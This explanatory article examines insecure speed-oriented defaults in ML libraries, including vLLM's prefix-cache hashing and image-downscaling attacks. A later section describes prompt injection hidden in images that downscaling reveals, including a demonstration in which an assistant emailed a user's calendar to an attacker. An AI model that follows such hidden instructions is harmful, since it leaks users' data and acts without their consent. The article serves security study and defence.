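# Default settings in machine-learning libraries that favour speed over security

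## What does it mean for a library default to favour speed over security?

A machine-learning library is ready-made code for building, training and running models, so developers don't have to write the underlying mathematics themselves. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) cites a 2024 survey of Python developers that put usage of scikit-learn at 67%, PyTorch at 60%, TensorFlow at 48%, Keras at 30% and XGBoost at 22%. A large share of the field's products and research therefore depends on a handful of libraries.

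Most library functions have settings, such as how to resize an image, which random number generator to use, or how many requests to process at once. A default is the value a library uses when the developer does not choose one. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes configuration as an interface that asks users questions. In those terms, a default is an answer that the library's authors filled in beforehand. This is usually welcome, since few people want to answer hundreds of questions before running a first program. A default favours speed over security when the library leaves off a safer setting that takes more processing time.

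People rarely change default settings. UIE, a usability firm, reported in *do users change their settings* (2011) that fewer than 5% of several hundred Microsoft Word users had changed any of the program's 150-odd settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, so nearly all of them were working without it. Professionals behave similarly. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) examined the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and of several hundred installations of the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Only 6.1% to 16.7% of the parameters, depending on the system, had been set by a majority of users. The team also studied 620 configuration problems reported by users, and traced between 17.5% and 53.3% of the errors to someone wrongly keeping a default.

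There is less evidence from machine learning itself, but it supports the same conclusion. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,000 code repositories attached to research papers and found that researchers did not change most of the available hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model and its training) in scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Those settings mainly affect how well a model performs, which researchers have good reason to care about. Developers are probably no more attentive to settings whose effects they cannot see.

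### One request through a deployed system

A serving engine is software, such as vLLM or SGLang, that runs a trained language model and answers requests. In a finished product it is one of several layers, each with its own defaults. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the engine that does the computation, the framework that hosts it and routes requests, the interface people see, and the tools developers use around it.

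Suppose a customer of some company uploads a photograph of a receipt to its assistant and asks for the total, and suppose the company runs vLLM. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, followed a text request through the engine's code as it stood in August 2025. With the image steps added, the route is roughly this:

1. The API server, the program that listens for requests over the network, accepts the message. Defaults here settle whether the sender needs a key and how large a file the server will take. Not all of them are lax: vLLM rejects images above about 179 million pixels unless the operator changes the limit.
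2. Preprocessing turns the message into numbers. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text with a number each. Other code decodes the photograph into a grid of pixel values, then crops and resizes it to fit the model. The resizing method is a default.
3. The scheduler puts the request in a queue, and the engine checks whether it has already done part of the work for an earlier prompt. It cuts the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens, computes a short label for each complete block with a hash function, and looks for that label among its stored results. This reuse, known as prefix caching, is on by default. The choice of hash function is a default too, and so is the rule that all requests may share the stored results.
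4. The GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic, works through whatever part of the prompt the engine could not reuse. It then produces the answer one token at a time, normally by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Defaults fix the precision of the numbers and the random number generator.
5. The engine converts the tokens back into text, and the API server returns the answer.

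Training follows a different route, often across several machines that exchange intermediate results over a network, and it has defaults of its own.

### Latency, throughput and the price of a millisecond

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. For chat systems, engineers pay particular attention to the time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per second, in requests or in tokens. Gordic explains that there is a trade-off between the two because a GPU processes requests in batches. With a larger batch, each read of the model's weights from memory serves more requests, which raises throughput. But past a certain batch size, each step takes longer, so every user in the batch waits longer.

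A single user wouldn't notice a three-millisecond delay, but the extra work adds up across many requests. If a safer setting adds three milliseconds of processor time to each request, a service that handles 1,000 requests per second will have enough extra work to keep three more processor cores fully busy. The slowdown is worse if the GPU has to wait. When vLLM's developers announced the V1 rewrite of their engine, they reported that one step of a small model on an NVIDIA H100 can take as little as about 5 milliseconds. If three milliseconds of other work had to finish before each such step, an expensive chip would sit idle for three milliseconds out of every eight.

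This explains much of how serving engines are configured. One stated goal of V1 was to "require zero configs by enabling features/optimizations by default". Prefix caching, for example, was off in the previous version because its bookkeeping could slow the server down when few prompts shared a beginning. The developers rewrote the bookkeeping so that caching reduced throughput by less than 1% even when no prompts matched, and made the engine several times faster when many did. They then turned it on by default. The announcement discusses the change only in terms of performance.

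### The same setting on a laptop and on a shared server

Whether that choice was risky depends on who else uses the machine. Security engineers set out such conditions in a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Digregorio and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can craft a malicious model file and wants to run code on the computer of whoever loads it. Without a threat model, it is hard to say what calling a setting "insecure" means.

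When prefix caching runs on a researcher's laptop, every prompt comes from the researcher, so the stored results can reveal only what the researcher typed. The same code with the same setting can also run on a server shared by a thousand tenants, meaning users or customers of the same running system. A tenant who receives an unusually quick first token may then be able to conclude that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

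vLLM's maintainers make the same distinction in their *Security* guide. They call unrestricted sharing appropriate for a server with one tenant. For a server with many, they advise attaching a secret value, the `cache_salt`, to every request, so that only requests with the same secret can reuse each other's results. The salt is opt-in, meaning it is off until someone turns it on, and they warn that it makes the cache less efficient. The chip maker NVIDIA also recommends isolating caches per tenant.

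Software with settings suited to private use can easily end up exposed to the public, and many such programs evidently have. Using a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines, Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 publicly reachable services built on 15 common tools as of April 2025. Almost half, 155,423, ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer that requires no authentication by default. Another 6,077 ran vLLM. The total counts broadly, since it includes general-purpose tools such as 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, and a reachable service has not necessarily been compromised.

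What a bad default can cost varies from case to case:

- Integrity of inputs. The model works on something other than what the user sent. vLLM lets clients label an image with an identifier of their own, which spares the server from hashing a large file again. If two clients pick the same identifier for different images, the second receives an answer about the first one's image. Here the default, hashing the content, is the safe choice and the faster route is the opt-in.
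- Confidentiality between tenants. In that same mix-up the second client learns something about a stranger's picture. Response times can leak information as well.
- A guarantee of privacy or robustness. Some methods come with a proof, for example that a trained model reveals little about any one person's data, or that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. If the proof assumes properly random numbers and the library supplies predictable ones, the guarantee may no longer hold.
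- Control of the machine. An attacker runs code of their own choosing on the server.
- Reproducibility. A second team repeats an experiment and gets a different result. This needs no attacker at all. Simon and colleagues found a wide gap between the tuning that researchers did and the tuning they described in their papers, which leaves readers unsure which values produced a result.

### Three grades of evidence about motive

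Anyone who says that a default trades security for speed is making a claim about why somebody chose it. Evidence for such claims comes in three grades.

The best evidence that a default favours speed over security is a statement from the library's maintainers. XGBoost's developers write in its *Security disclosure* that "for performance reasons" they decided against encryption and authentication for the part of the library that passes numbers between machines during training. PyTorch's developers give the same reason in its *SECURITY.md* for leaving authorization out of their own distributed features. XGBoost's decision is not strictly a default, because the library has no switch to turn encryption on, but a developer who never thinks about the matter ends up in the same position as with an insecure default. Opacus is a clearer example. It is a library for training PyTorch models with differential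 privacy, which adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. Its maintainers explain in the *FAQ* that a cryptographically secure random number generator is available as an option but brings "a large performance hit". They recommend experimenting without it, then turning it on and training the final model again from scratch.

The middle grade is a measured speed difference between the safer setting and the faster one. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's discussion forum, a user proposed replacing Python's built-in hash function with SHA-256, a cryptographic one. Hashing 50,000 tokens on an Apple M2 took 0.83 milliseconds with the built-in function and 3.64 with SHA-256. A later run on an Intel server processor took 1.53 and 7.78 milliseconds respectively. These figures show roughly how much slower the safer function is, but not that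 anyone picked the built-in function for its speed; it may simply have been the most convenient option. A reply in the thread calls performance "the key", but as a condition for accepting the change, not as an explanation of the original decision.

In the weakest grade, the motive is only inferred. In *Insecure by Default?*, a study of web frameworks, Li and Evans set out to understand the "usability and performance trade-offs" behind insecure defaults. They assumed from the start that such trade-offs explain the defaults. The software company Red Hat, which helps to develop vLLM, describes vLLM's security philosophy in its security bulletin *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) as one that "heavily emphasizes performance optimization" and makes administrators responsible for a secure environment. This is an informed reading, but a general philosophy does not explain why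 a particular setting has the value it has.

A high grade on motive is little indication of how much speed a default gains. Opacus' maintainers explain their choice but give no figure for the gain. The forum thread contains precise figures, but nobody in it states the reason for the original choice.

### Speed, convenience and plain mistakes

The best-known insecure default in machine learning, loading models with pickle, probably favours flexibility rather than speed. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so a model file from a stranger can take over the machine that opens it. Libraries adopted pickle because it is flexible. It can often restore a complete model in a single call, as Digregorio and colleagues describe. PyTorch's restricted loader, which became the default in 2025, accepts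 little beyond arrays of numbers and simple data types, and the developer has to supply the code that defines the model separately. Users of this loader give up convenience and compatibility with older files. Loading mechanisms that their developers promote as security-oriented can still be unsafe, and the same team found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in them that each let an attacker run code.

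Both motives can appear in one library. XGBoost's developers cite performance for the missing encryption, but they describe one of their uses of pickle as part of a "convenient helper function". A manipulated model file can also crash the program, and they say elsewhere in the document that checking a supplied file for every possible problem is impractical at present. This third reason sounds more like a shortage of developers' time than of processor time. Ollama presumably lacks authentication for convenience too, since checking a key takes almost no time but setting one up is an extra step for a newcomer.

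A safer setting may slow the user's work, remove a feature or add a chore. A faster algorithm or better hardware can reduce the slowdown, perhaps to nothing. Optimisation won't restore a lost feature or remove an added chore, so in those cases the developers have to redesign the format or the interface.

Bugs are also distinct from defaults. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues collected 683 vulnerabilities from seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy. Memory errors made up 33% and numeric errors such as integer overflow another 28.9%. Failing to release a block of memory is an accident, and no setting turns it off. The boundary is less clear for missing checks. The team attributed 31.4% of the vulnerabilities to problems with data types, including code that never verifies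 the shape of the arrays it receives. A programmer may have overlooked such a check or left it out to save time, and outsiders can't tell which unless the maintainers have said.

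## How can the default way of shrinking an image change what a model sees?

Preprocessing code usually has to shrink the photographed receipt from the earlier example before a model can read it. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, whereas VGG19, a widely used object-recognition network, accepts exactly 224 × 224 and Inception V3 accepts 299 × 299. Libraries offer several methods for this shrinking, called downscaling, and some of the defaults ignore most of the original pixels. Someone who knows which pixels the method uses can therefore make an image that shows one thing to people and another to the model.

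### Sampling through a moving window

*Resampling*, a teaching text from MIT, explains that a digital image is a grid of point measurements of a continuous scene. To shrink the image, software estimates the scene's value at a smaller set of points. For each pixel of the small image, it finds the matching position in the large one and computes a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a window of weights called the kernel. Nearest-neighbour scaling has the narrowest kernel and copies the closest pixel. Bilinear scaling, in its basic form, combines a two-by-two block of pixels and gives more weight to the closer ones. Bicubic scaling combines a four-by-four block.

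Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), worked out when this procedure leaves pixels out. Suppose the software reduces a row of n pixels to n′ pixels. The scaling ratio, β = n/n′, is also the distance the window moves between one output pixel and the next. If β is larger than the window's width, σ, the window skips some pixels, which then have no effect on the result. In one of their examples, a row of nine pixels shrinks to two under a window two pixels wide. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six source pixels have no effect.

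An image has two dimensions, so the loss multiplies. For a square image, the share r of source pixels that can affect the result obeys

r ≤ (σ/β)²

If the receipt photograph measures 4,000 × 4,000 pixels and the model takes 224 × 224, then β = 4,000/224 ≈ 17.9. With a bilinear kernel fixed at two pixels, r is at most (2/17.9)², or about 1.3%. Counting pixels gives the same answer, since each of the small image's 50,176 pixels depends on four source pixels, for a total of 200,704 out of 16 million. A fixed bicubic kernel would use about 5% of the photograph and nearest-neighbour scaling about 0.3%. Whoever supplies the image can cut each share to a quarter by doubling the length of the photograph's sides.

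Skipped pixels cause trouble even without an attacker. If the software samples a fine striped pattern too sparsely, the small image can show broad stripes that were never in the scene. Avoiding this effect, called aliasing, requires sampling at least twice as often as the finest detail in the image repeats. A user ran into the problem in *LANCZOS4 downsampling*, a thread on the forum of the imaging library OpenCV, after trying to shrink a 2,812 × 3,692 pixel picture with a method whose kernel spans eight pixels. A reply explained that the function ignores source pixels when it shrinks an image by more than a factor of eight. Even when reducing an image to one quarter, the person replying got an acceptable picture only with area averaging.

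### Wider windows and what they cost

The remedy is anti-aliasing, which averages over enough source pixels to keep fine detail from turning into false patterns. Area averaging, the simplest form, divides the source into blocks, one for each output pixel, and gives every pixel in a block equal weight. Its kernel is exactly β wide, so every source pixel contributes to the output.

A library can also stretch a bilinear or bicubic kernel in proportion to the scaling ratio, β. Pillow, the usual imaging library for Python, does this. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that Pillow 6.0 used kernels 2β wide for bilinear scaling and 4β for bicubic, while OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 used fixed widths of 2 and 4. For the receipt, Pillow's bilinear window would be about 36 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows would overlap, so most source pixels would contribute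 to several output pixels.

Wider windows take more computation. Area averaging has to read all 16 million pixels of the receipt photograph, about eighty times as many as the fixed bilinear kernel reads. Lohn (2020) warned in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* that anti-aliasing can be "orders of magnitude slower" for large images, but published no timings. Quiring and colleagues timed several methods on 2,000 images, using an Intel server processor. Area averaging and two protective filters of their own were clearly slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but the filters took only about a tenth as long as passing the image through VGG19.

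These findings are compatible, since a step can become many times slower and still be a small part of the total. But the only hardware the team listed was a CPU. A GPU would run the network much faster, so resizing would make up more of the delay. The team thought processing every pixel could be too slow for real-time systems and described the choice of method as a trade-off between security and performance.

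### Images built to change when they shrink

An attacker starts with a source image S, which people are supposed to see, and a target image T, which the model is supposed to receive. Quiring and colleagues state the task as finding the smallest change Δ to the source such that its scaled version matches the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, while keeping every pixel of the shrunken image within a small tolerance ε of the target. Every pixel must also stay within the normal brightness range, which is 0 to 255 in most files.

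A fixed narrow kernel makes it easy to hide a target image in a source image. When only 1.3% of the pixels affect the result, the attacker can leave the rest unchanged, and people see the source image with faint speckling. If every pixel counts equally, the attacker has to shift the average of every block, which alters so much of the picture that the target begins to show. Some pairs of images are hard to use even when the scaling method is weak. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a white source and a black target, where dark dots would reveal the manipulation.

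Researchers had already spent years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes tuned to make a network misjudge them. A scaling attack takes effect earlier, when the image is shrunk before the network receives it. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model or its training data. Making the network more robust wouldn't help, because the shrunken image can be an ordinary picture of something different from what the full-size image shows.

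The same trick can corrupt training data. Someone checking labelled photographs at full size would see sheep labelled "sheep", while the model would train on shrunken images of wolves with the same label. Xiao and colleagues described this possibility, and ways to get forbidden pictures past automatic content filters, but said they had no evidence of anyone doing it.

### Tests on frameworks and cloud services

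Xiao and colleagues were the first to show how widely the weakness applied. They wrote a small classification program for each of the machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and gave it a 672 × 224 pixel image that looked like a sheep but became a wolf when shrunk to 224 × 224. The attack worked against the default scaling method in all three frameworks, and against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling generally. They had not verified it against area averaging or Lanczos scaling, a smoother method with a wider kernel, and cautioned against treating a failed attack as a sign of safety.

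Resizing is hard to avoid, even with a fixed camera. The researchers pointed out that NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took 200 × 66 pixel images, a size that none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended could produce.

They then turned to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose internal settings were secret. They needed only 150 probing images to cover the plausible combinations of scaling method and input size, because common libraries offer few scaling methods and most networks then in use took square images between 201 and 300 pixels wide. For the main test, the team collected 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or anything similar, and altered each one to shrink to the same picture of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat" with the highest confidence. Azure's answers were more mixed,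 but it tagged over 60% of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began work on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the team.

An attack has to fool the model without people noticing the manipulation. Quiring and colleagues tested both requirements. They took 600 pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and spread them evenly over five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10. VGG19 then classified the shrunken images, and 36 people reported what they could recognise in a selection of the full-size attack images.

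The attack worked against the model with every library, including Pillow, where its lowest success rate was 87%. The libraries differed in how often people noticed the hidden images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, viewers missed most of them once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods they noticed every one. The researchers then designed attacks specifically for the stronger methods. When they limited how many pixels they could alter freely, the attack on Pillow had a success rate of 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area averaging, they could always produce the target, but only by overwriting so much of the source that parts of the target became visible in every image.

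Lohn, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested TensorFlow's anti-aliasing option. He combined 1,000 ImageNet photographs in pairs, so that each served once as the visible image and once as the hidden one. He then resized the combined images for the Inception V3 classifier, first with TensorFlow's default and then with anti-aliasing on. With the default, Inception classified 86.9% of clean images correctly. On the combined images, it identified the visible photograph 0.2% of the time and the hidden one 86.6% of the time, almost as often as if it had been given the hidden photograph itself. With anti-aliasing on, it identified the visible photograph 82.1% of the time and the hidden one 0.3% of the time, and the latter rate is about what guessing would achieve.

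The same images affected VGG16 differently because it uses a slightly smaller input size. VGG16 never recognised the hidden photographs, but stray pixels from them cut its accuracy on the visible ones from 71.3% to 34.3%. An attacker who gets the input size wrong can therefore still make a classifier less accurate without controlling its answer.

### Hidden instructions for assistants

The hidden image can make a classifier mistake a sheep for a wolf. It may do more damage when the model is an assistant that can read text in pictures and operate other software, because the image can contain instructions. Security engineers call this prompt injection, in which an outsider's text enters the model's input and the model follows it as though the user had written it.

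In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the combination on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, its programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the assistant Genspark. In each case the image looked harmless at full size, and the text became legible after the system shrank it. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model worked from the smaller one. According to Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, many newer models no longer require one fixed image size, but the systems around them may still shrink large uploads.

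In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded an image to Gemini CLI, and its hidden text led the assistant to email entries from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. The attack also relied on a second insecure default. Trail of Bits had connected the assistant to the automation service Zapier with Zapier's default configuration, which set `trust=True` and so approved every action without asking the user. If confirmation had been required, the hidden text could still have reached the model, but the user could have refused the email. Trail of Bits did not publish each product's scaling method or the attack's success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how often it works or whether it depended on an unchanged library default.

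The company also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool for producing and studying such images. It covers nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling.

Later attacks use feedback from the target model. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025) describes a program that repeatedly adjusts an image according to the model's responses. The paper reports that this succeeded in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for images prepared only once. It also reports that the attack reduced decision accuracy by over 45% in systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

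Attackers also have to find out how a system preprocesses pictures. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes fixed-resolution models, which resize every picture to the same square, from dynamic-resolution models, which largely preserve the scale of a picture's contents. Keeping the preprocessing secret is weak protection, because the paper's method only requires sending pictures and questions to a model and reading its text replies. For instance, an attacker can put small marks near the edges of a picture to find out whether the system crops it.

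### Today's defaults and the reasons for them

The main libraries still disagree about what should happen when a developer asks for a smaller image and specifies nothing else.

| Function | Default method | Anti-aliasing when shrinking | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow `tf.image.resize` | bilinear | off | `antialias=True` or the `area` method |
| Keras `resize`, as shipped with TensorFlow | bilinear | off | `antialias=True` |
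| OpenCV `resize` | bilinear | none | `INTER_AREA` |
| torchvision `Resize` | bilinear | on | `antialias=False`, for tensors only |
| Pillow `resize` | bicubic | always on for this method | nearest-neighbour scaling has none |

Pillow's default in version 6.0 was nearest-neighbour scaling, the weakest method, and its developers switched to bicubic in version 7.0. Code that called Pillow through torchvision, PyTorch's image library, already used bilinear scaling.

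The reference page for TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* explains how anti-aliasing widens the kernel but gives no reason for leaving it off by default. OpenCV uses bilinear scaling by default, but its *Geometric Image Transformations* recommends area averaging for shrinking an image because it generally looks best. It mentions speed only for enlarging, describing bilinear scaling as faster than bicubic and good enough. Since the same default applies to shrinking and enlarging, OpenCV's developers may have chosen bilinear with enlargement in mind, or kept it so that existing programs would keep giving the same results. Speed is a plausible reason for both libraries' defaults, because the safer methods read many more pixels, but this is an inference.

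An insecure default that looks like a choice for speed can instead be left over from a missing feature, as happened in torchvision, according to one of its maintainers. The library accepts pictures either as Pillow images or as tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch computes with. Until version 0.17, it applied anti-aliasing by default to Pillow images but not to tensors. *Change the default of antialias parameter to True* (NicolasHug, 2023) explains that PyTorch's resizing code for tensors had no anti-aliasing when the developers first added tensor support. By the time it did, turning it on would have changed the results of existing programs, so they left it off.

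The reasons for changing the default also had nothing to do with attackers. The same picture could shrink to two very different images depending on its format, which confused users and made models less accurate. In an earlier discussion, NicolasHug had compared the library's ready-made models on both formats and found that nearly all of them did significantly worse on tensors unless anti-aliasing was on, probably because the developers had trained them on pictures shrunk by Pillow. He proposed warning users for two releases before changing the default, so that no program's results would change without notice. PyTorch's *Resize* page gives consistency between the two formats as the reason for the switch.

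In Lohn's tests, by contrast, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. He attributed the loss to blurring, but the torchvision results suggest that a network may do best on images shrunk the same way as its training images. If so, the loss comes mostly from changing the method after training, and a team that trains a new model with anti-aliasing from the start might avoid it.

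Matching the method across libraries can be difficult. In *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?*, a developer who needed a small, efficient model found that OpenCV could not closely match the default output of Pillow and torchvision at low resolutions. Some developers deliberately choose the faster method. Lohn mentions an alternative version of torchvision that used OpenCV because it was faster, which made it vulnerable by default.

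### How much protection a better method gives

Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging wherever its equal weighting does not harm later analysis. For other cases, they propose a filter that runs before scaling and replaces each pixel the scaling method will use with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would then have to change about half the pixels in a neighbourhood to control the result. After this filtering, VGG19 gave the original classification for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. With a quicker version that uses a random neighbour instead of the median, the figure was between 88.1% and 97.7%, depending on the library and method.

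Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid downscaling altogether and limit the size of uploads, rather than rely on finding the least vulnerable algorithm. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing users a preview of what the model receives and requiring their explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups' different threat models. The 2020 tests measured whether an attacker could swap one photograph for another without a person noticing. Hidden instructions need only a few legible words somewhere in the picture, and a user of a command-line tool may not look at it closely. Evidence that 36 viewers could spot a hidden animal therefore does not show whether they would spot faint lettering. However, Trail of Bits' worked example targets OpenCV's bicubic method, which has a fixed narrow kernel. The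 company did not publish a demonstration against area averaging or kernels known to widen with the scaling ratio.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) supply part of that missing evidence in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They built letters into the texture of scenes such as foliage and woven cloth. The images were designed so that the models under test would miss the words at 512 × 512 pixels but read them after shrinking. Averaging fades the distracting texture but preserves the shapes of the letters, so these images do not depend on skipped pixels. A wider kernel would therefore not necessarily remove the text and could even make it clearer.

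Zhao and colleagues tested 300 cases on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the pictures were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 6.85% at 224 × 224, the size VGG19 uses. The researchers chose 64 × 64 as a stress test and did not assume that deployed models shrink pictures that far. They defined success by what the models reported and did not claim that people would overlook the text. Their rates are not directly comparable with those of Zeeshan and Satti, whose program could adjust each image to the target's responses, because Zhao and colleagues fixed all their test images before querying any of the models.

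Area averaging can also erase patterns that are plain to a person. If one pixel in a block becomes 20 levels brighter and another 20 levels darker, the average stays the same, so a pattern of such changes can vanish completely in the small image. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build pairs of images that call for opposite answers to the same question but reach a vision-language model as identical data, so the model cannot tell them apart however much it reasons. The team could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations it examined, and proved that its own type of construction was impossible for the other three. At the whole-number ratios in the study, area averaging is equivalent to a Pillow filter that allowed such pairs at every ratio the team managed to reconstruct.

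The recommendation from 2020 still stands. Area averaging makes it hard to plant a picture that only the model sees, whereas the pairs exploit details that people see but the model never receives. Any method that reduces 16 million pixels to 50,000 has to turn many different photographs into the same small image. Averaging all the pixels prevents an attacker from controlling that image with a few of them, but it can't preserve everything a person might notice.

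Some defences check whether an image stays consistent when it is scaled. Xiao and colleagues proposed comparing an image's brightness distribution before and after scaling. In their example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack image. Zhao and colleagues found that five general-purpose image transformations gave little protection against their hidden text, so they developed ScaleGuard, which checks an image's consistency at several scales. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% when attackers made no attempt to evade it, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when they had adapted their images to it once. It rejected none of the matching clean images.

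The risk also depends on what the model can do with the text it reads. When Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages and let an AI agent browse them, the agent picked up the hidden instructions more often than before, but the instructions changed its behaviour in only about 4% of cases. Whether the agent acted on them depended on its policy, its available tools and the state of the page. For a classifier, the shrunken image determines the answer directly, so turning on anti-aliasing removes most of the risk that Lohn measured. An assistant with access to a calendar and an email account also needs the confirmation step that Zapier's default configuration had switched off.

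## How can a fast hash function mix up cached work from different prompts?

In prefix caching, a serving engine computes a short label, or hash, for each block of a prompt and uses these labels to find earlier work it can reuse. If two different prompt beginnings receive the same label, the engine reuses work from the wrong prompt, and the model responds to text the user never sent. vLLM's original default hash function was fast, but someone could easily construct different beginnings with the same label.

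### From tokens to labels

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as the instructions, called a system prompt, that a company puts before every customer's question. An engine that stores the keys and values for those instructions doesn't have to recompute them for each customer.

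The numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it, so the engine can reuse them only if everything up to that point is identical. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the engine checks this. For a prompt of 50 tokens, it goes as follows:

1. The engine gets three full blocks of 16 tokens and does not cache the two tokens left over.
2. It computes a label for the first block by hashing a fixed starting value, the block's 16 tokens and any extra data that affects the result, such as the hash of an attached image.
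3. It computes the second block's label from the first block's label and the second block's tokens, and continues in the same way. Changing one early token therefore changes every later label.
4. It looks up the labels in order in a table of stored blocks and stops at the first one that is missing.
5. The GPU computes the keys and values for the rest of the prompt, and the engine stores each new full block under its label. When memory runs short, the engine discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

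Two prompts that share their first 40 tokens can share two blocks, or 32 tokens. The guide calls the technique "almost a free lunch" because it saves work without changing the model's output. The output stays the same only if each label corresponds to a single prompt beginning. vLLM's record of a stored block includes the label but not the tokens, so the engine cannot detect a false match.

### Fast and cryptographic hash functions

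A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Two different inputs collide when they produce the same value. Collisions must exist because there are far more possible inputs than values. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a block of 16 tokens has about 2²⁷⁵ possible forms, while Python's built-in `hash()` has at most 2⁶⁴ possible results. Security therefore depends on how hard it is to find two inputs that collide.

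Python's hash function is designed for fast table lookups. It does simple arithmetic on each number, which spreads ordinary data well enough, but the arithmetic is reversible, so someone who wants a particular result can work backwards from it. xxHash, another popular fast function, is also non-cryptographic according to its developers, who advertise it as "faster than RAM speed".

A cryptographic hash function is designed to resist deliberate attempts to find collisions. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256-bit values, and nobody knows a practical shortcut for finding two inputs that collide. Finding any such pair would take about 2¹²⁸ computations, and finding an input that matches one particular label would take about 2²⁵⁵.

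### How vLLM's labels became predictable

vLLM used `hash()` by default. The first block of a prompt has no predecessor, so the engine put Python's empty value, `None`, where the previous label would go. Up to Python 3.11, `hash(None)` depended on where `None` happened to sit in memory, which usually differed each time the program started. Python's developers replaced it with a constant in version 3.12 to make programs more reproducible.

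Python's defence against deliberate collisions did not protect vLLM's labels. Since version 3.2.3, Python has mixed a random seed into the hashes of text strings, because attackers could otherwise slow servers down with colliding inputs. But it does not add the seed to the hashes of whole numbers, and vLLM built its labels from whole numbers and `None`. With Python 3.12, every vLLM server running the same model therefore gave the same prompt the same labels, so an attacker could look for collisions on their own computer before contacting any server.

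A user named kexinoh reported the problem privately. It entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-25183 in February 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists no known workaround and advises all users to upgrade to version 0.7.2.

In that version, russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, made a small fix, replacing the empty value `None` with the string `'None'`, which Python does hash with its random seed, so the labels now differed each time vllm started. russellb acknowledged that SHA-256 would be the best protection but said it would affect speed and memory use, and did not see much for an attacker to gain. kexinoh pointed out that the old behaviour had not been properly random, since a memory address is easier to guess than a random number.

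The same discussion contains the best available evidence of why vLLM originally used `hash()`. A reviewer asked why the project didn't use BLAKE3, a cryptographic function it already used for images. Another maintainer, comaniac, replied that as far as they knew it was "just because" `hash()` has "decent performance for short texts". The reason for keeping the fast function in February 2025 is much clearer, because the maintainers gave it in their security advisory.

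### Accidental collisions

The chance of an accidental collision follows from the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. Among n labels there are about n²/2 pairs. If the labels are 64 bits long and evenly spread, each pair matches with probability 1/2⁶⁴, so the chance of at least one collision is about

n²/2 × 1/2⁶⁴ = n²/2⁶⁵

The chance of a hash collision is roughly 1 in 90 billion for a cache of 20,000 blocks and 1 in 37 million for a cache of a million. It becomes substantial only when there are billions of blocks.

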